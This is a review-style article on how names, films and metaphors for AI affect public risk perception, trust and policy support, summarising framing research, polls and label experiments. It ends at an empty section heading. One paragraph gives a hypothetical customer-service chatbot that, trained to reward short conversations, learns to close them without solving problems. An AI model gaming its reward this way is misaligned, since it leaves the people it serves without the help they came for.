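# How Labels, Fiction and Metaphors for AI Affect Public Risk Perception and Policy Support

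## How can a name, a film or a metaphor change how risky something seems?

Most people know little about how a new technology works, so their opinions of it rest partly on things like its name, the films they have seen about it and the comparisons that journalists and politicians draw. Psychologists and communication researchers have studied these influences for decades in areas such as nuclear power, crime on television and party politics, and more recently in artificial intelligence (AI).

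A survey about software that ranks public housing applications by need could ask half of its respondents whether they approve of "a computer program" doing this work, and the other half whether they approve of "an artificial intelligence" doing it. Only the label would differ. If the second group approves less, those respondents may assume that the software is more capable or that nobody supervises it. They may also be thinking of a film, or just dislike the sound of the phrase. Some of these reasons are better grounds for an opinion than others, but an average approval score does not distinguish between them.

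### Labels, metaphors and two kinds of framing

A label is a word or phrase that names a technology, such as "AI", "algorithm" or "superintelligence" (AI that surpasses the best humans in nearly every field). A metaphor describes AI as something else, such as a tool, a mind or an arms race. A fictional reference names or shows something from a story, such as the robot in the *Terminator* films. Framing means presenting a subject so that some aspects of it stand out, and it includes labels, metaphors, fictional references and the choice of what to emphasize in a text.

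Equivalence framing describes the same facts in different words. In *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, Brugman (2025) gives the example of saying either that two-thirds of voters favor a policy or that one-third oppose it. Emphasis framing stresses different facts or considerations about the same subject. For example, a politician talking about homelessness can focus on children who lose a safe place to live or on the cost of emergency shelters.

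The distinction between the two is not sharp, because even logically equivalent wordings may carry different information. A speaker who chooses "two-thirds in favor" probably likes the policy, and listeners can reasonably infer that. Brugman takes this point from the psychologists Sher and McKenzie.

Labels for AI are hard to classify as either equivalence or emphasis framing. Replacing "computer program" with "artificial intelligence" in the housing question leaves the software unchanged, as in equivalence framing, but the terms are not synonyms. Most computer programs are not AI, so a respondent who reads "artificial intelligence" learns something about the software, or thinks they do. "Superintelligence" differs even more, since it usually refers to a much more capable kind of system. Brugman classifies metaphors as emphasis framings, which seems right because calling AI a tool draws attention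 to the person using it, and calling its development an arms race draws attention to rivals. Brugman also co-wrote a review of political communication experiments, which found that about nine in ten framings were emphasis framings. When opinion changes in an emphasis framing experiment, people may simply be responding to different information.

### Four routes from framing to judgment

A name, film or metaphor can change perceived risk most directly by changing what people infer about a system. Someone who hears "artificial intelligence" may conclude that the software learns, or that it makes decisions nobody checks. Two respondents can therefore answer the same question while imagining different systems. This can happen without any emotion, and researchers will have trouble detecting it unless they also ask what people believe the system can do.

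Priming means making an idea easier to recall just before a judgment. It matters for risk because people often judge how likely an event is by how easily they can recall examples, a shortcut psychologists call the availability heuristic. *The framing effect and skin conductance responses* gives the standard example that people overestimate the likelihood of plane crashes and underestimate that of car accidents because news media cover rare events more heavily than common ones. Showing people a picture of a hostile film robot just before a question about AI could work the same way, with an invented example instead of a real one, but only evidence can show whether it does.

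Cultivation, the shaping of beliefs by long exposure to similar stories in the media, is much slower. George Gerbner and colleagues began studying it in the 1970s by looking for differences between American television and reality. Crime, for example, is at least ten times as common in prime time as in reality, according to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Audience Research*. They also compared heavy and light viewers. The textbook site A First Look reports that heavy viewers put the share of society working in law enforcement at 5%, while light viewers put it at 1%. Across five decades of such research, the average correlation between viewing and beliefs is weak but fairly stable, at about 0.1. If films have cultivated expectations about AI, the process took years, and one clip in a survey cannot reproduce it.

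A name, film or metaphor can also change how risky something seems by changing how people feel about it. The psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues use "affect" to mean a sense, conscious or not, that something is good or bad. It arises very fast, and *The affect heuristic* (Slovic, Finucane and colleagues, 2007) notes that a single word such as "treasure" is enough to produce it. *Affect, risk, and decision making* (2005) separates "risk as feelings", the quick and intuitive reaction to danger, from "risk as analysis", which uses logic and evidence. The affect heuristic is the habit of using the feeling in place of an estimate of the risk.

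Dread is the feeling most closely associated with this work. In a 1978 study by Baruch Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues, members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands rated 30 activities and technologies on nine characteristics, such as how new the risk was and how much a person could control it. The ratings fell along two dimensions. Dread risk covers hazards that seem catastrophic, fatal and frightening at a gut level, while unknown risk covers those that seem new, slow to take effect and poorly understood.

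In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the exercise online with 75 people in the United States in August 2013. The order of the 30 items by perceived risk had changed little in 35 years (the rank correlation was 0.83), and two similar dimensions accounted for 84% of the variation in the nine ratings. Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey later found the two dimensions again in the average ratings of 382 people, using a list that included novel hazards, but support for them was modest at the level of individual respondents.

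The 2013 data give only mixed support for the idea that AI seems risky because it is both new and hard to understand. More dreaded hazards got higher risk scores, but hazards high on the unknown dimension got lower ones. Newer hazards were seen as riskier when the other eight characteristics were held constant. Thirty items are few for a model with nine predictors, so neither result is strong evidence.

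Strong feelings about an outcome can also lead people to disregard how likely it is, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls probability neglect. *Ethical dilemmas are really important to potential adopters of autonomous vehicles* describes an experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee in which people's attraction or aversion to an emotionally charged outcome hardly depended on whether its chance was 1% or 99%. For the same reason, someone who has just pictured human extinction might give similar answers about a risk of one in ten and one in ten thousand.

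In practice, these routes overlap. According to Newswise, the psychologist Emir Efendić found in an experiment with 143 people that risk judgments were more strongly linked to ease of recall than to affect. Recalling occurrences of a risk also changed how people felt about it. A frightening image may therefore prime people and cause dread at the same time.

### What a survey experiment can show

Suppose a survey finds that people who watch many films about hostile robots are more afraid of AI. The films may have frightened them, people who already worry about AI may seek out such films, or a third factor, such as an interest in technology news, may lead to both. Cultivation research has struggled with this problem from the start. A person in a dangerous neighborhood might both fear crime and spend more evenings at home watching television, so fear and viewing would go together even if television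 had no effect. Researchers can adjust only for the third factors they have measured.

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly give respondents different wordings or images and compare their answers. Random assignment gives the groups roughly the same mix of ages, politics and viewing habits, so any difference in their answers that is too large to be luck must come from the wording or image.

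Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, used this design to test the affect heuristic, repeating an experiment from 2000. Their 1,552 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. Each participant then read short texts of one type, which stressed high risk, low risk, high benefit or low benefit, and rated everything again. The interesting result is the change in the quality that the text did *not* discuss:

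| Text stressed | Average change in the other rating |
|---|---|
| High risk | Benefit fell by 1.01 points |
| Low risk | Benefit rose by 0.74 points |
| High benefit | Risk fell by 0.62 points |
| Low benefit | Risk barely changed (down 0.14) |

A text about danger can make a technology seem less useful without mentioning its uses. This fits the idea that people judge both risk and benefit from one overall feeling, but it does not prove it. Efendic and colleagues point out that they did not measure whether feeling links the two judgments, and that people may read "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good". Surveys about many technologies also find that people tend to see less benefit where they see more risk, and *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public Challenge* (2024) builds on that research to study views of AI.

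Randomized experiments also have limits, because most measure an answer given moments after a single exposure, while real debates last for months and contain opposing messages. *Framing Effects* describes a survey experiment by Bechtel and colleagues (2015) during a heated Swiss referendum on immigration, in which voters fell back on their existing party attachments whichever way the issue was framed. Opinions on AI may currently be less settled, which would leave more room for framing.

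Label experiments also lack a neutral control group, because a survey question has to name or describe the technology somehow. An experiment on images can use a group that sees no image as its control. If people are warier of "AI" than of "a computer program", the experiment shows a gap between the two terms, but not whether "AI" raised concern or "a computer program" lowered it.

### Reading the size of an effect

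Researchers use different scales, so they often convert results to an effect size called d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual answers spread):

d = (average of treated group − average of control group) / standard deviation

Researchers conventionally call a difference of 0.2 standard deviations small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Suppose a group that read an alarming text about AI scores 0.2 standard deviations higher on concern than a control group. If answers follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, about 58% of the treated group lies above the control average, compared with 50% if the text had no effect. On a five-point scale with a standard deviation of one point, the average shifts by a fifth of a point. Everyone could have moved slightly, or one person in five could have moved a whole point while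 the rest didn't change.

Every estimate also has a margin of error. With 500 people in each group, the standard error of a small d is about √(1/500 + 1/500), or 0.063, which gives a 95% margin of about 0.12 either way (1.96 × 0.063). If an experiment of this size finds exactly no difference, the result is compatible with true effects from −0.12 to 0.12. That rules out a d of 0.2 or 0.5, but not 0.1. With 100 people per group, the margin grows to 0.28, so finding no difference wouldn't rule out even a d of 0.2. For results in percentages, two groups of 500 give a margin of about six points on the difference when opinion is evenly split.

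Effects in this field are often small, so margins of error matter. Amsalem and Zoizner (2020), in *Real, but Limited*, pooled political framing experiments and found that framing had a real but limited effect. For AI, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, found a standardized difference (d) of 0.17 between responses to a hopeful sentence and an alarming one among US adults in March 2020. With about 500 people in each group, the plausible range is roughly 0.05 to 0.29. Voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa were already common at the time, but ChatGPT would not be released for more than two years.

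### Concern, trust and policy support

The size of an effect also depends on whether the survey measured concern, trust or policy support. Concern is how worried people are, trust is their willingness to rely on a system or on the people who run it, and policy support is stated agreement with a measure such as regulation, funding, a pause or a ban. The three can move independently, so a more worried public will not necessarily trust AI less or want stricter rules. A person can fear AI and still oppose a ban, perhaps because they think a rival country would carry on regardless. Someone else can trust a chatbot for recipes and still want the government to license the company that makes it.

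The 2013 risk survey shows that people can rate something as very risky without wanting its risk reduced. Fox-Glassman and Weber asked participants how much safer each item would have to become for its risk to be acceptable, and told them that an unacceptable risk called for serious action such as legislation. Handguns had the highest perceived risk of all 30 items, at 77, yet the average answer was that their current risk was about acceptable. Motor vehicles scored only 50, but participants who had rated risks wanted them to be nearly eight times safer. Across all items, perceived risk had no significant correlation with the desired reduction, whereas the correlation in the 1978 study was about 0.7. Part of this result may be an artifact, because the sample was small and an average near "acceptable" can hide a split between people who want handguns made much safer and others who would tolerate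 more risk. Still, a rise in concern about a risk is weak evidence of a rise in support for any particular law.

People who say that AI worries them may be thinking of lost jobs, surveillance or fake videos, all of which can happen even when the software does what its makers want. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend, and misalignment is the failure to do so. For example, a company might want a customer service chatbot to solve people's problems, but train it by rewarding every conversation that ends quickly. The chatbot may then learn to close conversations without solving anything. It could do this without being angry, conscious or hostile to customers. Alignment risk is the possibility of the same kind of failure in systems capable enough to do serious harm.

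## What do people have in mind when a survey asks about AI?

Two people answering the same survey question about AI may be imagining different systems, such as a chatbot that helps with homework and a robot from a film. Any label, image or metaphor in an experiment acts on ideas that people already have, so it helps to know which ideas are common.

### Chatbots, film robots and doorbells

In February 2026 the polling organization Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults to say in their own words what first comes to mind when they think of AI. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about three in ten named chatbots, in general or by brand. Another 8% mentioned robots or science fiction, including the films *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. A further 7% mentioned images and videos, and 6% mentioned generative AI (software that produces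 text or pictures) or large language models (the systems behind chatbots).

Few people thought of devices. Pew had no separate category for devices, but only 2% named virtual assistants, 4% named the internet or technology in general, and less than 0.5% named driverless cars. In the same survey, 35% said they had a smart speaker and 18% a doorbell that uses AI. Many people evidently own AI products but think of something else first when they hear the term "AI".

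Pew Research Center (2026) asked for the first "type of artificial intelligence (AI)" that came to mind, wording that encourages people to name a product. Someone whose first thought was of losing a job may have written "ChatGPT" anyway. Only 4% gave a negative view of AI and 1% mentioned work, but these figures probably understate how many people had such worries in mind. The figure for science fiction is probably too low as well, since a film may have been someone's second thought. Pew had not asked the question before, so there is no earlier figure to show whether film robots came to mind more often before ChatGPT.

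People's experience of AI has changed. In December 2022, weeks after ChatGPT's release, 26% of US adults told Pew they had heard or read a lot about AI. By February 2026 the figure was 48%, and 49% used chatbots.

### Twelve thousand metaphors

A product name gives little idea of how someone thinks the product works. Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked people for comparisons instead. They recruited 12,933 Americans through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and collected answers in 12 of the 16 months from May 2023 to August 2024. The participants read the question "What is the best metaphor for how AI works?" and completed a sentence beginning "AI is like". After removing unusable answers, including some that ChatGPT appeared to have written, the researchers had 11,790 metaphors.

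A computer program grouped metaphors with similar meanings into 50 clusters, and the researchers merged these by hand into 20 "dominant metaphors". About nine in ten answers fit one of the 20.

| Metaphor | Share | Metaphor | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | 10% | Child | 4% |
| Brain | 10% | Synthesizer (combines elements into something new) | 3% |
| Search engine | 9% | Teacher | 3% |
| Assistant | 8% | Friend | 2% |
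| Robot | 8% | Lifeform | 2% |
| Computer | 7% | Animal | 2% |
| Library | 5% | Unexplored realm | 2% |
| Future shaper | 5% | God | 1% |
| Genie | 4% | Folklore character | 1% |
| Mirror | 4% | Thief | 0.5% |

No single comparison dominates. Some of the robot answers mention the Terminator, but the most common comparisons are to ordinary things that store, find or process information. The wording of the question encouraged such answers, because it was about how AI *works*. A question about what AI might *do* to people would probably have produced more than 57 comparisons to a thief.

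Cheng and colleagues also scored each metaphor for anthropomorphism, which means attributing human qualities such as intention or feeling to something that is not human. Their method hides the word "AI" in a sentence and uses a language model to estimate which pronoun is likely to fill the gap:

score = log [ (P(he) + P(she)) / P(it) ]

P is the probability of each word. For "AI is a teacher", the model compares "He is a teacher" and "She is a teacher" with "It is a teacher". The human pronouns are more probable, so the score is above zero and the metaphor counts as anthropomorphic. The score describes the language someone used, which may differ from what they believe. A person who compares AI to an assistant may only mean that it carries out instructions.

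The researchers scored each metaphor for warmth (seeming kind and friendly) and competence (seeming capable) using 6,180 words that earlier work had linked to high or low levels of each quality. A language model turns every word into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for words with similar meanings. The researchers subtracted the average embedding of the cold words from that of the warm words to get a direction from cold to warm. A metaphor's warmth score is the cosine of the angle between its embedding and that direction, so it ranges from −1 to 1. They calculated competence scores the same way.

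By this measure, Americans described AI as both warm and competent. All 20 dominant metaphors had positive average scores on both qualities except "thief", which scored as cold. But some individual scores look wrong. The complaint "It grinds my gears" and "Shoddy thief" both scored as warm, while "Like an imaginary friend" scored as cold. Such errors partly cancel out over thousands of answers, so comparisons between months or groups are more believable than the claim that the public sees AI as warm.

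During the study, the share of anthropomorphic metaphors rose by 34% and average warmth by 41%, while competence fell by 8%. Participants more often compared AI to teachers, friends, assistants, children, gods and robots, and less often to computers, search engines, mirrors and synthesizers. These percentages are relative changes, and they compare different groups of people rather than the same participants over time.

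Women and non-binary participants, whom the researchers analyzed together, used more anthropomorphic metaphors than men. Non-white participants used more than white participants, and people over about 37 used more than younger ones. The groups that used more of these metaphors did not all trust AI more, since non-white and older participants trusted it more than white and younger ones, but women trusted it less than men did. The age result needs particular caution because the average age was under 38 and, in a typical month, fewer than 3% of participants were 65 or over. About two-thirds of the sample also had at least a bachelor's degree, although Cheng and colleagues call it nationally representative.

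### How well metaphors predict trust

After giving their metaphor, participants rated their trust in AI (whether it would be accurate, safe and good for most people) and their willingness to adopt it, for example by relying on its information or sharing their feelings with it. Cheng and colleagues then tested how well the metaphors predicted these ratings. Their full statistical model accounted for 21% of the variation in trust and 18% of the variation in willingness to adopt (r² = 0.21 and 0.18).

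A model without metaphors, using only the month, the participant's gender, race and age, and how often they used AI, already explained 12% and 10% of the variation in the two ratings. The 20 metaphors added two or three percentage points, and the scores for warmth, competence and anthropomorphism added another five or six. Frequency of AI use was the strongest single predictor of both ratings. Among the metaphors, "thief" was associated with low trust, and "brain" and "god" with higher trust. A person's metaphor therefore gives some indication of their attitude to AI, but the full model leaves about four-fifths of the variation in trust unexplained.

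The result is also only a correlation. Thinking of AI as a wise friend might lead people to trust it, trusting it might lead them to think of it that way, or a few good experiences with ChatGPT might produce both. The order of the questions is another problem, because someone who has just written that AI is like a thief may rate it as less trustworthy than they otherwise would have. Cheng and colleagues say that their data cannot support causal claims.

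### What a middle option does

Most polls do not let people explain what they have in mind. Dreksler, Law and colleagues reviewed existing surveys in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (January 2025) and found mixed evidence on whether people were more positive or negative about AI. They warned that results depend heavily on question wording, sampling and timing.

More recent US surveys find clearly more negative than positive views of AI. The Our World in Data article *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five of them. All five used probability samples, which means the pollsters selected people at random instead of accepting volunteers. Three of the surveys show how much the answer options affect the results.

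Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults in June whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports a May survey in which 3,270 adults could say that AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers March telephone interviews in which 1,397 adults had to choose between more harm and more good unless they volunteered that they had no opinion.

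| US poll, 2026 | Negative | Middle option | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Gallup, May | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Quinnipiac University, March | 55% | Not offered | 34% |

Negative answers outnumber positive ones by at least four to one with a middle option, and by about 1.6 to one without it. Quinnipiac's results are 16 points higher for harm and 25 points higher for good than Gallup's, and 11% gave no opinion. Together, these add up to the 52% in Gallup's middle category. People in the middle may lean slightly toward the positive, but this was not an experiment, and the two polls differed in other ways. Gallup's result concerns society in general, while Quinnipiac University (2026) asked about "your day-to-day life". Quinnipiac's interviewers had also read out a definition of AI earlier, with creating text and images as examples.

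A middle answer can also hide a lack of opinion. Eileen Yam of Pew told 80,000 Hours in an interview that Pew often offers "not sure" as an option, and that around a fifth of people choose it on some questions. The question about concern and excitement has no such option. Some of the 37% who said "equally" may have strong feelings both ways, and others may have no particular feelings.

Quinnipiac's March poll asked about excitement and concern separately. It found that 35% of adults were very or somewhat excited about AI and 80% were very or somewhat concerned. These add up to 115%, so at least 15% must have been both. Pew's 9% is the share of Americans whose excitement outweighs their concern, so it leaves out people who are excited about AI but at least as concerned.

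### Products, daily life and society

Two polls from 2025 seem to contradict each other. When Ipsos asked Americans whether "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks", 42% agreed and 41% disagreed. In Pew's poll, 50% were more concerned than excited about AI, and only 10% were more excited than concerned.

The questions differ enough to explain much of this. Ipsos asked about products, which people often choose to use, and about benefits instead of feelings. It also gave people a favorable statement to accept or reject, a format that tends to raise agreement because some respondents agree with almost any statement. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists other Ipsos statements from the same series, including one that such products have profoundly changed "my daily life". Statements like that may lead people to think more about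 their own use of AI than about its effects on the country.

The small survey firm Second Raven tested this idea in *What Do People Really Think About AI?* by putting the Ipsos question to 500 US adults on October 30, 2025. This time 50% agreed and 20% disagreed. An AI interviewer then asked them what they had been picturing. Most had thought only about effects on individuals, such as saving time, and 62% of this group agreed while 10% disagreed. Among the 36% who had considered effects on society, such as job losses, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed.

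Second Raven goes too far in concluding that what people had in mind entirely determined their answers. The interviewer asked people what they had in mind only after they had answered, so some may have looked for reasons to fit their answers. People who worry about society may also differ in other ways from those who don't. The group that considered society had only about 180 members, which gives a margin of error of about seven percentage points. The firm was also promoting its own interview method.

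Pew's February 2026 survey is a better test because the same people answered both versions. 16% expected AI's impact on society over the next 20 years to be positive, and 40% expected it to be negative. When asked about the impact on "you, personally", 23% expected it to be positive and 31% negative. The answer options were identical, so changing the subject from society to oneself cut the gap between negative and positive answers from 24 points to 8.

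Other surveys show a similar difference. University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 US adults in October 2025 and found that 48.6% saw AI as very or extremely risky for society, but only 34.7% saw it as that risky for the average American. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 30% of employed people were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete. Ipsos itself got a much more negative result when it asked about society. In *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, 35% of Americans called AI's impact on society today negative, 10% called it positive, and most called it mixed.

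### Which results survive a change of wording

Roser argues that more Americans are negative than positive about AI however the question is asked. This is true of all five surveys in the comparison, whether they asked about feelings or about harm and good, and with or without a middle option. The two surveys not in the table are the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July, and an Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults for ABC News and *The Washington Post* in October. In the Ipsos poll, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good".

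It does not hold for every question about AI. In December 2025, the pollster RMG Research asked 1,000 registered US voters whether "artificial intelligence (AI) programs like ChatGPT" were good or bad for America, and 41% answered good and 40% bad (Napolitan News Service, *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters*, 2025). For *Support for AI Development* (2026), Jones has asked 11 Americans a day since April 2024 how far they agree with "I support further development of artificial intelligence". Average support over the last 30 days of the data, in May 2026, was low but positive, at 0.46 on a scale from −3 to 3.

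Sampling may account for part of the difference. Jones's participants are Prolific users, and Roser left out polls of volunteers because they can be badly wrong. But the Ipsos, Napolitan and Jones questions also all differ from those in the five surveys in ways that could soften the answers. They ask about products, name a familiar chatbot, or ask people to endorse a statement in favor of AI.

Whether Americans appear to be growing more worried about AI depends on the question and the starting year. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) describes concern as rising over the years, and it has risen from 37% in November 2021 to 52% in June 2026. The 2021 survey took place a year before ChatGPT's release, when few people had knowingly used AI. It asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave the harmless examples of recognizing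 speech and pictures. The wording had changed by December 2022, but this made little difference to concern, which stood at 38%. Concern then rose to 52% by August 2023, with no further change in wording, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since.

In Gallup's polls, the share of people who see AI doing more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Quinnipiac's equivalent figure rose from 44% to 55% between April 2025 and March 2026. In Napolitan's polling, "good" led by 20 points in July 2025 but by only one point in December, and Jones finds that support has been falling since about April 2025. Opinion has clearly worsened since 2025 on most of these measures, but in Pew's polling, concern rose only two points over the past year.

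Many Democrats and Republicans are concerned about AI, though the size of the gap between them again depends on the measure. In June 2026, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans told Pew they were more concerned than excited. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were "very concerned", a much larger gap. Including those who were "somewhat concerned" raises the figures to 89% and 78%.

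Americans also express concern about far more extreme risks when a poll raises them. Roser cites a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Roser takes this to mean that 73% believe the risk exists, but a person can be somewhat concerned about something they consider very unlikely. The question itself mentioned human survival, so the answers do not show how many people would have thought of it unprompted. Someone who normally associates AI with chatbots has to imagine a very different system to answer, and may well borrow the details from a film.

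## Is the same system judged differently when it is called AI?

Software that makes or supports decisions goes by many names. The European Commission's ethics guidelines on AI use "algorithms", "AI systems" and "robots", while the EU's data protection law refers to "automated means". In experiments on hiring, medicine and bail, researchers have told participants about "an algorithm", "a computer program", "machine learning" or "a robot", often with little further description. If the name alone changes people's answers, some of the disagreement between those studies may come from the terms they used.

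Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, tested this in two experiments with native English speakers recruited through Prolific, more than three-quarters of them in the United Kingdom. The paper first appeared in August 2021 and was finalized in spring 2022, so the experiments took place before ChatGPT, when few people had knowingly used AI.

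### Ten terms and no other information

In the first experiment, each of 397 people saw one of ten terms, or about 40 people per term. The terms were "algorithm", "artificial intelligence", "automated system", "computer", "computer program", "decision support system", "machine learning", "robot", "sophisticated statistical model" and "technical system". Earlier studies had used all of them for software that makes or supports decisions. Unlike "superintelligence", none of them implies that the software surpasses people.

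Participants learned nothing about what the system did. They rated their agreement, from 1 to 5, with statements about six properties. Each statement contained their term, as in "artificial intelligence is controllable by humans" or "a robot has intentions". Langer and colleagues then compared the ratings for "artificial intelligence" with those for each of the other nine terms, adjusting for how much participants liked dealing with technology. They also calculated how much of the variation in ratings the term accounted for.

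| Property | Variation explained by the term | Ratings of "artificial intelligence" |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 44% | Lower than "computer", "computer program" and "algorithm", higher than "robot" and "statistical model" |
| Tangibility (having a clear shape in mind) | 36% | Lower than "computer" and "robot", higher than "algorithm" and "machine learning" |
| Competence | 18% | Higher than "decision support system", "statistical model", "machine learning" and "algorithm" |
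| Controllability | 14% | Lower than "computer", "computer program" and "robot" |
| Human-likeness | 14% | Higher than most other terms |
| Complexity | 11% | Higher than "computer", "automated system" and "decision support system" |

With ten groups and 397 people, chance would explain about 2% of the variation on average, so even the figure for complexity is well above chance. The most surprising result is that participants saw a robot as more controllable than artificial intelligence. Perhaps people find it easier to imagine switching off a robot than switching off "artificial intelligence".

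The 44% for familiarity is not evidence of a very large framing effect, because computers really are more familiar than sophisticated statistical models. The experiment gave participants only a name, with no system to judge, so it did not test whether people judge the same system differently under ten names. The results for competence and human-likeness are more worrying, because a program that sorts job applications does not acquire intentions when its makers call it artificial intelligence.

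The same participants then rated how well their system would perform 13 tasks, from 1 (worse than a human) to 5 (better than a human). The term made no significant difference to these ratings. Compared with "artificial intelligence", average ratings for the other terms ranged from 0.14 points lower for "decision support system" to 0.04 points higher for "computer". The margin of error was about ±0.27 points, so the study could have missed a modest effect. The task mattered far more than the term. Participants rated systems 1.84 points higher at predicting the weather than at diagnosing mental illness, about ten times the gap between the highest- and lowest-rated terms.

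Langer and colleagues suggest that the comparison with a human made people lump all ten terms together as "not a human". The name may also have lost its influence because people now knew what the system was for. Someone asked about weather forecasts, for example, can draw on what they already know about them. Both explanations fit the results, and both imply that the large differences in the table depend on people knowing almost nothing else about the system.

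### Two decisions at work

The second experiment gave people more information, using two scenarios from an earlier study by Lee, who had compared reactions to decisions by "an algorithm" and by a human manager. Lee found that people considered the algorithm less fair and trusted it less when the decision seemed to need human skills, as in hiring or evaluating staff. For more mechanical decisions, such as assigning or scheduling work, the differences were small and not statistically significant.

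Langer and colleagues kept one scenario of each kind. In a customer service center, the system evaluates an employee called Chris by analyzing the content and tone of recorded calls. In a factory, it uses data on past breakdowns to decide which machine component Chris should check. They tested the terms "artificial intelligence", "algorithm", "automated system", "computer program", "robot" and "sophisticated statistical model", and added a human manager for comparison. Each of the 622 participants read one scenario with one decision-maker.

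Everyone who read about a system also read that it decided "autonomously without human intervention", whether it was called a "computer program" or "artificial intelligence". Any difference in how people rated the two therefore can't be due to a difference in human supervision.

In the call center, participants rated the decision as fairer when the system making it was called "an algorithm" or "a sophisticated statistical model" than when it was called "artificial intelligence". They also trusted the system more under those two names, and under "robot", than under "artificial intelligence". Langer and colleagues describe these as overall effects, but their analysis uses the call center as the baseline and estimates the factory separately, so the figures apply only to the call center. "Sophisticated statistical model" got the most favorable ratings of the six terms in the call center but the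 least favorable in the factory. The phrase may sound reassuringly careful for judging a person's performance but needlessly elaborate for checking a machine part.

The term used for the system had no significant effect on ratings of procedural justice, meaning whether the procedure seemed unbiased and otherwise proper. The study measured fairness and trust with one question each, but averaged seven questions for procedural justice. Langer and colleagues suggest that a term could raise some of the seven answers and lower others, so that the effects cancel out. But an average of several questions is normally more reliable than a single answer, so the lack of an effect on procedural justice is also a reason to be cautious about the fairness and trust results.

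Comparisons with the human manager only partly matched Lee's. In the call center, participants rated the system as less fair and less trustworthy than the manager under every term. In the factory, they did not rate the system significantly less fair than the manager under any term, but they trusted it significantly less when it was called "artificial intelligence", "algorithm", "automated system" or "sophisticated statistical model". The differences in trust for "computer program" and "robot" were not significant. Langer and colleagues conclude that the choice of term could have decided whether their study supported or contradicted Lee's findings.

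That conclusion is stronger than the data support. Lee used the word "algorithm" and found no significant gap in trust for this task, while Langer and colleagues used the same word and did find one. Something other than vocabulary must explain the difference, and it may just be chance. Each combination of term and scenario had only about 44 participants, so a comparison between two of them has a margin of error of roughly 0.42 standard deviations. One term can easily show a significant gap while another does not, even if people react to them almost identically.

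### Computers, machine learning and chatbots

In *Effect of wordings on public perception toward Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Ragot, Martin and Michaud-Redon, from a research institute in France, collected words related to AI from 705 people, then tested how such terms affected the anxiety of 552 others. People viewed computers more favorably than "robots" and "new technologies". This result also predates ChatGPT, and it fits the high familiarity and controllability of "computer" in the British data. It is weaker evidence about "AI" itself, since the clearest contrast was between computers and everything that sounded newer.

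Collins and Jones (2023), in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Social Trust in American Institutions*, ran a larger American survey experiment on trust in institutions that use AI. They collected 18,758 responses through Google Surveys between July 2020 and April 2021, again before ChatGPT. Some people rated, on a seven-point scale, how far they trusted those in charge of American police precincts to do what is best for society. Others answered the same question about precincts "that use Artificial Intelligence systems". Average trust was 4.53 without the mention of AI, just above the midpoint of the scale, and 3.73 with it, just below the midpoint. Trust fell by 0.42 points for companies and by less for hospitals. It rose slightly for government agencies, which Collins and Jones find puzzling. They suggest that Americans may trust the government even less than they trust AI.

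Unlike most label experiments, this one has a proper baseline, because people can rate the police without any mention of technology. It also compared AI with "machine learning algorithms", smartphone apps and two kinds of staff training. In most cases, trust fell notably more for AI than for any of these, including machine learning. This is some evidence that "artificial intelligence" sounds worse than a more technical name for much of the same technology.

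The result may also reflect what people imagined the technology was doing and who was using it. A question about police who use AI probably makes many Americans think of facial recognition, which several states had restricted by then. "Machine learning" has fewer associations of that kind. Companies that used AI were not typical, at least in 2020, so some respondents may have thought of large technology firms they already distrusted.

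Since ChatGPT, researchers have also tested a newer word. Chacon, Montecino and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems*, compared "algorithm" with "chatbot" and several other terms. In a study of 115 people, participants chose between human advice and advice from a system with one of these names. In a second study, 568 people received a random term and one of two tasks, predicting stock prices or judging romantic attraction. The second study measured how far people followed the advice as well as what they said they preferred, using a quantity called the weight of advice:

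weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

People preferred an adviser labelled "algorithm" to one labelled "chatbot" and gave its advice more weight, both on stock prices and on attraction, which is supposedly more subjective. Weight of advice measures how far someone moves from their first guess toward the advice, from 0 if they ignore it to 1 if they adopt it completely. If someone first guesses that a share will cost $100, hears advice of $120 and settles on $105, the weight is 5/20, or 0.25.

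This result is useful because following advice is closer to real behavior than agreeing with a statement about trust. It makes sense if people associate chatbots with conversation and mistakes, and algorithms with calculation. There seems to be no comparable experiment yet on "agent", the word companies now use for AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

### When people know what the system does

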